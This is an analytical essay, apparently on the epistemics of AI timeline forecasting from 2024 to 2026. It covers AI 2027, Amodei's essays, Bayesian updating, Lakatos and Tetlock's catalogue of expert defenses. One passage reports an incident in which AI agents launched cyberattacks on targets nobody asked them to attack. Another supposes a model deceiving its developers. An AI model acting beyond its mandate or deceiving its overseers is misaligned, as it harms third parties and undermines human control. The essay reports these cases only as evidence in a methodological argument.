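# Telling evidence-driven updates from defensive revisions among AI forecasters and strategists, 2024–2026

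## The forecasters and plan authors, and what counts as a revision

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence are published estimates of when AI systems will reach a named level of ability. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, though definitions vary. Plans set out what companies or governments should do before such systems arrive. Both go out of date quickly, and between 2024 and 2026 a new model, measurement or disappointment appeared every few months. People who had published forecasts or plans either changed their stated views or explained why they saw no need to.

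An *update* is a change of stated belief whose direction and size follow from new evidence. A *defense* is a reply to adverse evidence that keeps the central claim and adjusts something around it, for example by redefining a key word or calling a test unfair. A defense may be sincere, and it may be justified, since tests sometimes measure the wrong thing. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, and the first step is to establish who claimed what.

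### Five camps

The best-known short-timeline forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, under the name AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its main premise is that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, and over the course of 2027 the AIs overtake all humans at all tasks. *AI 2027* says that last stretch could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

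Heads of AI companies also make forecasts. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defined "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. In January 2026, he repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further. His premise is scaling, the observation that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable mental skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. Sam Altman of OpenAI took a similar view in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that the takeoff had already started.

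The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the same month that *AI 2027* came out. The essay starts from nearly the opposite premise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new methods, the products companies build on them, and the adoption of those products each move at their own speed, and that adoption is slow. They therefore expect large economic and social effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. They reject "fast takeoff" scenarios and consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

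Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a prominent sceptic of language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) rests on the premise that making these systems bigger will not by itself make them reason reliably. He thinks the field will have to combine them with methods that handle explicit symbols and rules.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect catastrophe. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow modern AI through training rather than designing it piece by piece, so nobody can choose the goals it ends up with. They believe a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would pursue its own goals and humanity would not survive. They want an international halt. They commit to very little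 about dates because they consider the outcome much easier to predict than the timing.

These writers differ in how easily they can be shown to be wrong. *AI 2027* attached events to particular months. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities but tried to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. A critic could follow Yudkowsky and Soares for years without finding a missed date. Counting visible errors would therefore mostly penalize whoever had been most specific, and would be a poor measure of who responds to evidence.

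### Forecasts, premises and recommendations

A person who "changes their mind about AI" may have changed a forecast, a premise or a recommendation. A forecast is a claim about what will happen and when. A premise is an assumption that a plan rests on, such as how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, or whether rival countries will cooperate. A recommendation is a claim about what people should do. Narayanan and Kapoor divide their own thesis in much the same way, into a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it.

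One piece of evidence can change the three by different amounts. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) responds to a finding that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. He changed his forecast a lot, and now expected AI to fully automate AI research sooner. He became only moderately more confident in a related premise, that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence (an "intelligence explosion"). That premise depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, the labor produces more effective research, and the research yields better AI. Davidson now thought the first link was much stronger than he had believed, but he changed his view of the second only a little, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later.

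People can also agree about a forecast but disagree about the premise that gives it meaning. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a company founder who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ crucially in how much they think benchmark scores reveal about the distance to human-level AI. A record score should therefore change Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's. If Erdil had said beforehand how little such scores meant to him, leaving his forecast unchanged after one would not be a sign of stubbornness.

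The stakes are highest for recommendations, and Amodei changed his within a year. In January 2026 he advocated limited rules for the time being, and wrote that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. This looks like an update, since he had named the kind of evidence that would move him and then cited evidence of that kind. But his January condition set no threshold, so many events could have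 met it. He also did not concede that earlier calls for a slowdown had been right. He maintains that models in 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time.

Forecasters can also publish recommendations when their timelines have barely changed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the *AI 2027* group report almost no change in their timelines and mention that they had just published a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

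### Timelines, medians and modes

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a named capability. People quote a single date from it, such as the mode or the median. The *mode* is the most likely date, and the *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached the capability. The two often differ because there is a limit to how soon AI could reach it but hardly any limit to how late.

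The table shows an invented forecast, made in 2025, and an invented revision of it.

| Year of arrival | First forecast | Running total | Revised forecast | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% | 11% | 39% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% | 9% | 48% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% | 9% | 57% |
| 2031 | 7% | 72% | 7% | 64% |
| 2032–2035 | 12% | 84% | 12% | 76% |
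| Later or never | 16% | 100% | 24% | 100% |

In the first forecast, the mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until the middle of 2029. The forecaster can therefore say in good faith that 2027 is the most likely year and that AI will probably not arrive by the end of it (the chance that it won't is 72%). The revision moves eight percentage points from 2028 and 2029 to the far end of the distribution. The mode stays at 2027, and the median moves back about nine months to early 2030. A reporter who compares the old mode with the new median will write that the forecaster has pushed the date back by three years.

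Something similar happened to *AI 2027*. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his mode 2027, while Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post, explained that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the articles had compared an old mode with the output of a new model, and had treated Lifland's settings in that model as Kokotajlo's view. The authors admitted that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median had lengthened by then,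 though the headlines did not reliably show by how much, and it has since shortened again.

Forecast dates for different milestones can't be compared either. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecasts were a superhuman coder by 2030 and AGI a year later. The group's more recent forecasts use two further milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The other is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

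### What happened between August 2025 and November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to a mixed reception, and many users had expected a bigger leap. Opinion shifted the other way in early 2026. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood around METR's chart as having gone from feverish to panicked, and by April Kokotajlo and colleagues were writing that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Several results in mathematics followed in the autumn, including one from OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence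 and the U.S. Economy*, cite the problem's "recent apparent resolution" as an example of AI speeding up research. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The effect on the economy was still small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculated that data center construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

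METR's speedup estimate is uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. And the speedup may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A second METR study, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), gives that caveat some support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* tested models on messier work as well. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced nothing that METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom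 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The GDP figures are weaker evidence for either camp than they look. Furman measured demand, meaning spending on buildings and chips, most of which went to imports. He did not measure productivity gains, and he calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also find small effects on productivity so far, though they finished most of their analysis in June 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect small effects. But *AI 2027* also predicted that effects on the world would begin to compound only in 2027, so small effects in 2026 barely help to distinguish the two accounts, while small effects in 2029 would distinguish them.

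### Sincere, right, and responsive to evidence

Whether people are sincere, whether they turn out to be right and whether they respond to evidence are separate questions. In mid-2024, Lifland shortened his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035. He later wrote that he had forgotten the reason, but thought it was partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He was sincere, and events since then have mostly moved in the direction of his revision, but he had little evidence for it, even if the opinions of well-informed friends count for something. A forecaster can also weigh every result fairly and still be wrong because the results available that year were misleading.

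Sincere people can also be defensive about their views. For example, someone who believes that language models cannot reason may see one solve a hard problem and honestly conclude that the solution must have been in the training data, which is sometimes true.

The size of a revision means little unless we know what the person expected beforehand. After METR's report on Anthropic, the *AI 2027* forecasters changed their views a lot, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz hardly changed his. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) explains that he had already made his major updates. Both reactions could be correct. He also points out that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Because that forecast is on record, anyone can work out how surprised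 Greenblatt should have been. Without a dated statement to back it up, a claim to have seen something coming is worth little, since anyone can make it afterwards.

Outsiders can't know what forecasters and strategists are thinking, but they can look for four things in what they publish: predictions with a date and a criterion, made before the outcome was known; equal weight for equally strong evidence, whichever side it helps; definitions that don't change between the forecast and the verdict; and a plain acknowledgment when a named deadline has passed.

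## What probability theory and philosophy of science require of an honest revision

Probability theory doesn't settle what anyone should believe about AI, but it does restrict how a belief may change. The main restriction is Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then one multiplication:

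*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a credence (a personal probability) of 20% to the claim that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. An evaluator is about to publish a study of research speed at one company. The forecaster thinks the study has a 60% chance of finding a large speedup if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio for that finding is 3. If the study finds a large speedup, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a credence of about 43%. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or one half, and the credence falls to about 11%.

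How impressive the result looks doesn't affect this calculation. Mowshowitz had already made his major updates, so he could leave his views unchanged after METR's report on Anthropic without breaking the rule.

The forecaster can also work out, before the study appears, what the credence will be afterwards on average. Call the claim H and the finding of a speedup E:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

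= P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The second line is the average of tomorrow's two possible credences, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the study has a 28% chance of finding a speedup, and 28% of 43% plus 72% of 11% is 20%, the forecaster's starting credence. Today's credence has to equal the expected value of tomorrow's, so anyone who expects, on average, to be more confident next year should be more confident now.

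Now suppose that the forecaster would accept good news and go to 43%, but would dismiss a disappointing study as badly designed and stay at 20%. The average of the possible credences is then about 26%. Before anyone has seen the study, this forecaster can already expect to gain confidence from it, which the rule forbids. So giving equal weight to welcome and unwelcome evidence is a matter of consistency. It doesn't mean taking equal steps, though. The honest version of the forecaster rises 23 points or falls 9, because the disappointing result was the likelier one. (Real people often get the weights wrong, overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found.)

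### Changes that a forecaster can see coming

The words "on average" matter, because the likely direction of a change is often obvious. Someone who is 95% sure that no company will announce AGI this year will probably be 100% sure next January. They have a 95% chance of gaining five points and a 5% chance of losing ninety-five, so the average change is zero.

A small credence should rarely become a large one. It can have at most a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold, because otherwise its expected value tomorrow would be higher than its value today. For doubling, the limit is one half. A sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% should thus be at least 90% confident of never reaching 10%, even after several more generations of better models. Likewise, people who are 99% sure of catastrophe should be at least 90% confident that they will never give survival a one-in-ten chance.

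If the sceptic does go from 1% to 10% over a couple of years of unsurprising progress, the 1% was probably too low, and the sensible thing is to admit it. Staying close to 1% to look consistent would be a second mistake.

Some people should expect to become more worried for a while. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives by 2035, a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, and none if it doesn't. Their overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then 12%. As AGI's arrival becomes certain, that estimate will rise towards 20%, then most likely fall to zero when things turn out fine. They can expect this rise and still be consistent, because there is also a 40% chance that AGI doesn't arrive and the estimate falls to zero. But this reasoning only justifies a rise to 20%. If their estimate is 50% when AGI arrives, they must have learned something new about the danger itself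 or been wrong before.

Someone who counts evidence of danger must also count evidence of safety. If catching a model deceiving its developers would raise their estimate of the danger, a careful search that finds no deception has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

Long runs of errors in one direction look worse than this, but they can also be honest. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) tries to explain why professional forecasts of interest rates and growth lean to one side, and why past revisions predict the next errors. In its simulations, forecasters followed Bayes' rule but had to learn from the data how interest rates behave over the long run. Quarterly changes carry little information about that, so the forecasters learned extremely slowly, and in one exercise they were still far from the truth after 70 years. Their errors resembled those of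 real forecasters when they began by believing that changes in interest rates fade sooner than they do. Forecasters who began with the opposite belief made the opposite errors, and those who began at the truth showed no pattern.

All of this is consistent with the expected-value rule, because the rule averages over every future the forecaster considers possible, while an outsider sees only the one that happened. Farmer and colleagues expect quick learning where a pattern repeats often, as in weather. AGI has never arrived, so forecasters have no such pattern to learn from. Three revisions in the same direction therefore don't show that a forecaster is ignoring evidence, although anyone could also use slow learning as an excuse.

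### Measuring how much a mind has changed

An outsider can sometimes check a series of revisions without knowing what evidence lay behind them. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a person's credence moves with how much more certain the person becomes. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the credence, so it peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50% and is zero when the person is sure either way. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This is because, when a credence goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus reduction equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*), which averages zero since *q* on average equals *p*.

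Suppose a forecaster's credence in some milestone by 2030 goes from 0.50 to 0.35, then 0.60, then 0.80. The squared changes are 0.0225, 0.0625 and 0.04, for a total movement of 0.125. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09. The forecaster therefore moved about 40% more than the gain in certainty would account for. The excess comes from the middle step, which undid the first one and crossed back over 50%.

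A mismatch between one forecaster's belief movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) and uncertainty reduction proves almost nothing, because the two are equal only on average and honest paths vary widely. For a single path that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin reject honest updating with 95% confidence only if movement exceeds 5, or 2.69 with a sharper argument. A forecaster would have to swing by 25 points 44 times to exceed even the lower threshold. No single path can have so little movement that it counts as evidence against honest updating, so the test can't detect stubbornness in one forecaster, which is what most people want to detect.

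Pooling many paths can make the test informative. Augenblick and Rabin advise a total movement of at least 3, which would take 24 paths like the one above. They had far more than that from a project in which over three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average the forecasts moved 20% too much, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Someone who revised a single AI forecast four times a year, in steps like those in the example, would need about 18 years to produce enough movement for the test.

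The test also needs the probability of a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if people report only an expected value, such as next year's inflation, no sequence of reports is suspicious in itself, however much the reports vary. We can't judge whether a change is large without knowing the range of outcomes they had in mind. Similarly, when AI forecasters publish only a median date, a move from 2028 to 2032 may be large or trivial, depending on how wide the distribution was.

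### What happens when nothing happens

A median date can also move when the only news is that AGI hasn't arrived. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 spreads the probability of AGI arriving evenly over the ten years 2026–2035. The median is the end of 2030. After two years without AGI, the forecaster rules out 2026 and 2027 and spreads the probability evenly over the remaining eight years, so the median is now the end of 2031. The median has moved one year later in two years, though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything else.

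Over the same two years, the credence in AGI by the end of 2030 falls from 50% to 37.5%, because only three of the eight remaining years come before that deadline. A forecaster whose median is still the end of 2030 has therefore revised their forecast, even though the published date is the same. Getting back to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, and it is fair to ask what that evidence was.

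With other distributions, the median recedes faster. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always between six and seven years away, in 2032 for a forecast made at the start of 2026 and in 2036 for one made at the start of 2030. If the forecaster is unsure of the yearly chance, the median should recede by more than a year for each year that passes without AGI, because each such year is evidence that the chance is lower.

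A forecaster who keeps postponing a predicted date, even as often as Elon Musk, isn't necessarily being defensive. But the postponement does contradict any earlier near-certainty. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, another gave it 40%, and it doesn't arrive. The first gave this outcome a 5% chance and the second gave it 60%, so the miss favors the second forecaster by twelve to one. If the first then gives 95% to the end of 2029 and misses again, the chance of both misses was 1 in 400 by that forecaster's own numbers. The forecaster then needs to change the method as well as the date.

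### Popper and Lakatos on saving a theory

Bayes' rule needs likelihoods, and most people who argue about AI never state any. Philosophers of science have approached the same problem without numbers. Popper (1957), in *Science*, was impressed by the risk Einstein took in predicting that starlight bends near the sun. If astronomers had found no bending during the eclipse of 1919, Einstein's theory of gravity would have failed. Popper contrasted this with Marxism, whose early adherents made testable predictions. When those failed, their followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

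Philosophers call this kind of repair *ad hoc* because its only purpose is to save the theory. Popper points out that such a repair is always available but makes the theory harder to test. He also describes the fortune-teller's trick of making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail. He proposes that people agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation.

A theory alone rarely predicts anything. To predict a planet's position from Newton's laws, an astronomer must also supply its mass, its speed and a list of the other bodies nearby. Each of these is an *auxiliary assumption*, a secondary claim needed to derive the prediction. When the prediction fails, logic shows only that the theory or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false. This is called the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem.

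Blaming an auxiliary assumption instead of the theory has often been the right choice. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly as the Earth goes round the sun, but for almost three centuries nobody could see this. Astronomers kept the theory and assumed that the shift was too small for their instruments. Better telescopes proved them right in 1838, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) uses an example from chemistry. William Prout had proposed that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine came out at 35.5. Chemists had wrongly assumed that their purified chlorine was a single substance, when it is a mixture of two kinds of atom.

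Lakatos concluded that people should judge a series of revisions rather than a single theory. The series belongs to a *research programme*, which has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters won't give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when they meet contrary evidence. Adjusting the belt is normal. The programme is *progressive* if each new version predicts something that earlier versions and rival theories did not, and some of those predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if its supporters only explain failures after they happen. Lakatos counted changing what words mean to remove a contradiction among the worst repairs.

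Suppose a forecaster predicted that AI agents would handle most customer service calls by the end of 2026, and they don't. The forecaster blames liability law. This revision is progressive if the forecaster then predicts faster adoption in countries with looser rules and is right. It is degenerating if the forecaster redefines "handle" as "assist with" without saying so.

It is hard to foresee whether such a repair will succeed. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where the planet had to be, and found Neptune. Gershman (2019), a psychologist, cites the case as evidence that resisting refutation isn't always a flaw in human reasoning. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, but none turned up. Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's replaced it. The explanation had the same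 form both times, and only a search of the sky could show which one was right. Programmes can also degenerate for years and then recover, so a verdict of "degenerating" is provisional. This is a weakness in Lakatos's account for anyone who wants to know when to give up.

### When an auxiliary deserves the blame

When a prediction fails, Bayes' rule can divide the blame between a theory and an auxiliary assumption. The standard example is the moon, whose motion appeared to be speeding up over the centuries. In the nineteenth century, John Couch Adams found an error in an older calculation, and Newton's theory no longer accounted for the speedup. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that tidal friction and similar effects on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this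 was rational and supports the argument with plausible probabilities.

Dorling gives the theory a starting credence of 90% and the auxiliary 60%. Given the observation, they can't both be true. If the auxiliary is false, something unknown is disturbing the moon's apparent motion, and the observation is about equally likely whether Newton was right or wrong. The remaining case is that the auxiliary is true and Newton is wrong. Dorling's most important number is his estimate for this case, that only about 2% of the credence in rival theories belonged to ones that would have produced such an effect. The first two rows below are his, and the other two change his inputs.

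| Theory before | Auxiliary before | Share of rivals that predicted the result | Theory after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 2% | 89.7% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 90% | 2% | 56% | 7% |
| 90% | 60% | 100% | 78% | 13% |
| 90% | 95% | 100% | 31% | 66% |

In the first row, the theory's probability barely changes and the auxiliary's drops sharply. The second row is more surprising, because the auxiliary started out more probable than the theory and still loses far more probability. Newton's theory keeps most of its probability in both rows because its rivals couldn't explain the moon's motion either. If the rivals did predict the result, the theory loses more, and it loses the most when its supporters had been sure of the auxiliary (the last row). Dorling puts Marx in that position because Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall, nearly everyone else expected them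 to rise, and Marx would have dismissed beforehand the excuses that could explain the rise.

The philosopher Michael Strevens, whom Gershman cites alongside Dorling, worked out the general rule for evidence that counts against a theory only by showing that the theory and the auxiliary can't both be true. The last two rows follow this rule. The strength of an excuse depends on how probable its user thought it was before needing it. Someone who said in 2024 that a benchmark was a poor measure of reasoning can say so again after an unwelcome score, but the excuse is weaker coming from someone who spent that year quoting the benchmark.

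An obvious objection is that the table only moves the problem into the starting numbers. A person who wants to keep a theory can choose 2% where an opponent would choose 60%. Dorling's conclusions hold over a wide range of inputs, but the arithmetic cannot stop people from picking their inputs after they have seen the result.

### Four tests for the public record

That objection is the best argument for requiring forecasters to publish predictions with a date and a criterion before the outcome. Such predictions fix some of the inputs before anyone knows which ones will be convenient. Lakatos similarly describes Popper's idea of intellectual honesty as stating in advance when one would give up a position. These predictions also show how surprised a forecaster should be, but a single miss shows little, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

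*Equal weight for equally strong evidence* follows from the expected-value rule. To apply it, an outsider needs pairs of similar results with opposite implications, ideally from the same source. For example, a writer might quote METR's time-horizon estimate when it rises and call it meaningless when it stalls. One such pair may have an innocent explanation, but it is harder to excuse a writer who finds flaws in every unwelcome study and in no welcome one.

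The demand for *definitions that stay the same between forecast and verdict* comes from Lakatos's complaint about changed meanings. Forecasters have good reasons to redefine terms, because early definitions of AGI were crude. But an honest forecaster scores the old forecast under the old definition before announcing the new one. A forecaster who skips that scoring may still be right about AI, but can't count the old forecast as a success.

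*Acknowledging a passed deadline* is the easiest of the four, so doing it earns little credit, and failing to do it is stronger evidence of a defensive revision. Lakatos quotes Popper's warning that any system becomes defensible if its supporters may delete inconvenient observations, and saying nothing about a missed date is a way of deleting one. How much a forecaster should change after the miss depends on what they said before. With the even spread over ten years, each year without the event moves the median date six months later, whereas a miss after a 95% forecast may mean abandoning the whole model.

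Two people can pass all four tests and still update in opposite directions on the same event. Suppose both give AGI by 2030 a credence of 30%, and an AI then proves a famous conjecture in a form that a computer can check. One thinks this was 60% likely if AGI is near and 20% likely if it isn't, and goes up to 56%. The other thinks companies would focus on checkable problems if general ability had stalled, so puts the likelihoods at 30% and 45% and goes down to 22%. But with those likelihoods, the second person would have to go up to about 35% if the AI had failed to prove the conjecture. A sceptic who would have become more sceptical either way is breaking the expected-value rule, and no choice of likelihoods can justify that.

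## Experiments and long-run studies of how experts handle being wrong

Once a forecaster has stated likelihoods, Bayes' rule determines how far a belief should move. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how far experts' beliefs actually move. He asked specialists in politics and economics for forecasts and went back to them once the outcomes were known. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers almost 20 years of this work. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes the basic method, in which an expert rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One question might be whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

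On some questions, Tetlock also collected the numbers needed to apply Bayes' rule. Experts said how confident they were in their own view of the forces at work, and how likely each outcome would be if that view was right and if its main rival was right. Tetlock called this a reputational bet. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and gives some outcome a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if the rival is. If that outcome occurs, the odds on the theory go from 4:1 to 4:3, so by the expert's own numbers, confidence should fall to 57%.

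Experts who won such bets readily became more confident. Those who lost mostly changed their views much less than their own earlier probabilities required. "Hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who explain most things with one big idea, did worst. "Foxes", who draw on many smaller ideas, came closer to updating by the required amount. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, quotes Tetlock's description of the best forecasters as "eclectic thinkers who are tolerant of counterarguments". When Tetlock asked experts to recall their old forecasts, they also tended to remember giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had.

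Tetlock tested experts for double standards in a 1999 article, *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*. He asked them to imagine that historians had found new archival evidence on a question that divided them, such as the nature of the Soviet system. Some experts read that the evidence favored their side, and others that it favored the opposing side. They found more fault with the research when they disliked its conclusion. Testing whether experts weigh favorable and unfavorable evidence equally requires this kind of paired comparison, which is much easier to arrange with invented evidence than to find in the public record.

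### The list of defenses

The 1999 article and the book also catalog the arguments experts used after a failed forecast. The examples below are illustrations, and the last column lists something an outsider could look up.

| Defense | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were never met | "Shock therapy didn't fail in Russia, because nobody really tried it." | Did the forecast name the conditions? |
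| Outside shock | "Growth was on track until the oil price collapsed." | Was the shock really outside the theory, and was it big enough? |
| It nearly happened | "The 1991 coup in Moscow almost saved the Soviet Union." | How close was it, according to people with no stake? |
| Wrong timing | "Quebec will leave Canada, only later." | Is there a new date? |
| Politics is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast this sort of thing." | Did the expert say so before forecasting it? |
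| The right mistake | "It was safer to overestimate the Soviets than to underestimate them." | Did the expert offer a probability or a warning? |
| Bad luck | "I said 80%, and one time in five I'll be wrong." | How did the expert's other 80% forecasts do? |

None of these defenses is absurd. Any single forecast made with less than certainty can miss through bad luck, so the bad-luck defense fails only when someone needs it too often. People who use the right-mistake defense confuse a forecast with a recommendation. It can be sensible to prepare for a Soviet attack that you think has a 10% chance of happening, but that doesn't justify forecasting 60%.

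Tetlock found these arguments suspicious because experts whose forecasts had failed endorsed them more than experts whose forecasts had come true, even though luck and narrow escapes must have helped some of the successful forecasters too. Tetlock (1998) examined this pattern for near misses in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*. Experts rejected the idea that history had almost gone differently when it threatened their preferred account of the past, but embraced the same kind of idea when it rescued one of their forecasts. Both tendencies were stronger in people who scored high on a need for closure and simplicity.

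The economist John Cochrane is among those who have defended hedgehogs. Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the 2005 book and a later symposium had already considered each of his points. The case for hedgehogs is better than their scores suggest because, as Lakatos argued, somebody has to stay with a theory in trouble long enough to find out whether it recovers. That is a reason to keep working on the theory, but not to stay 80% sure of it.

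### Good news and bad news in the laboratory

Tetlock's experts answered messy questions with their reputations at stake. Economists have tried to isolate one part of the problem by using evidence of known strength to test whether people give more weight to evidence they like.

In *The Good News–Bad News Effect* (2011), David Eil and Justin Rao ranked people in groups of ten, by intelligence in one task and by looks in another. Participants estimated their chances of holding each rank, then learned three times whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen group member. Their revisions stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news, but after bad news they were noisier and depended much less on how strong the news was.

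In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Markus Möbius and colleagues gave several hundred students an intelligence quiz and asked them to estimate their chance of being in the top half. The students then received four signals, each with a 75% chance of being correct. A student who starts at 50% should go to 75% after one good signal. On average, students moved only about 35% as far as they should have, which would take this student to about 59%. They moved about 15% further after good signals than after bad ones. Both biases shrank when the signals concerned a robot's performance instead of the student's own.

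The general underreaction to evidence was much larger than the bias toward good news, and not every study finds that bias. Kai Barron tested for it with money at stake instead of self-esteem, and found no asymmetry and average updating close to Bayes' rule. Alexander Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, compared questions about ability, questions about money and questions on which participants had no reason to prefer either answer. People updated unevenly on all three types, including the neutral one, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. The effect seems to depend on the setting, so these studies don't justify assuming that AI forecasters discount bad news by a fixed amount.

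Political camps are also a poor guide to who is rigid. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, tested rival theories about ideology and belief updating in two preregistered studies of 6,181 Americans and found very small associations.

A forecaster who barely moves after bad news may therefore be just as slow to react to good news.

### What happened when prophecy failed

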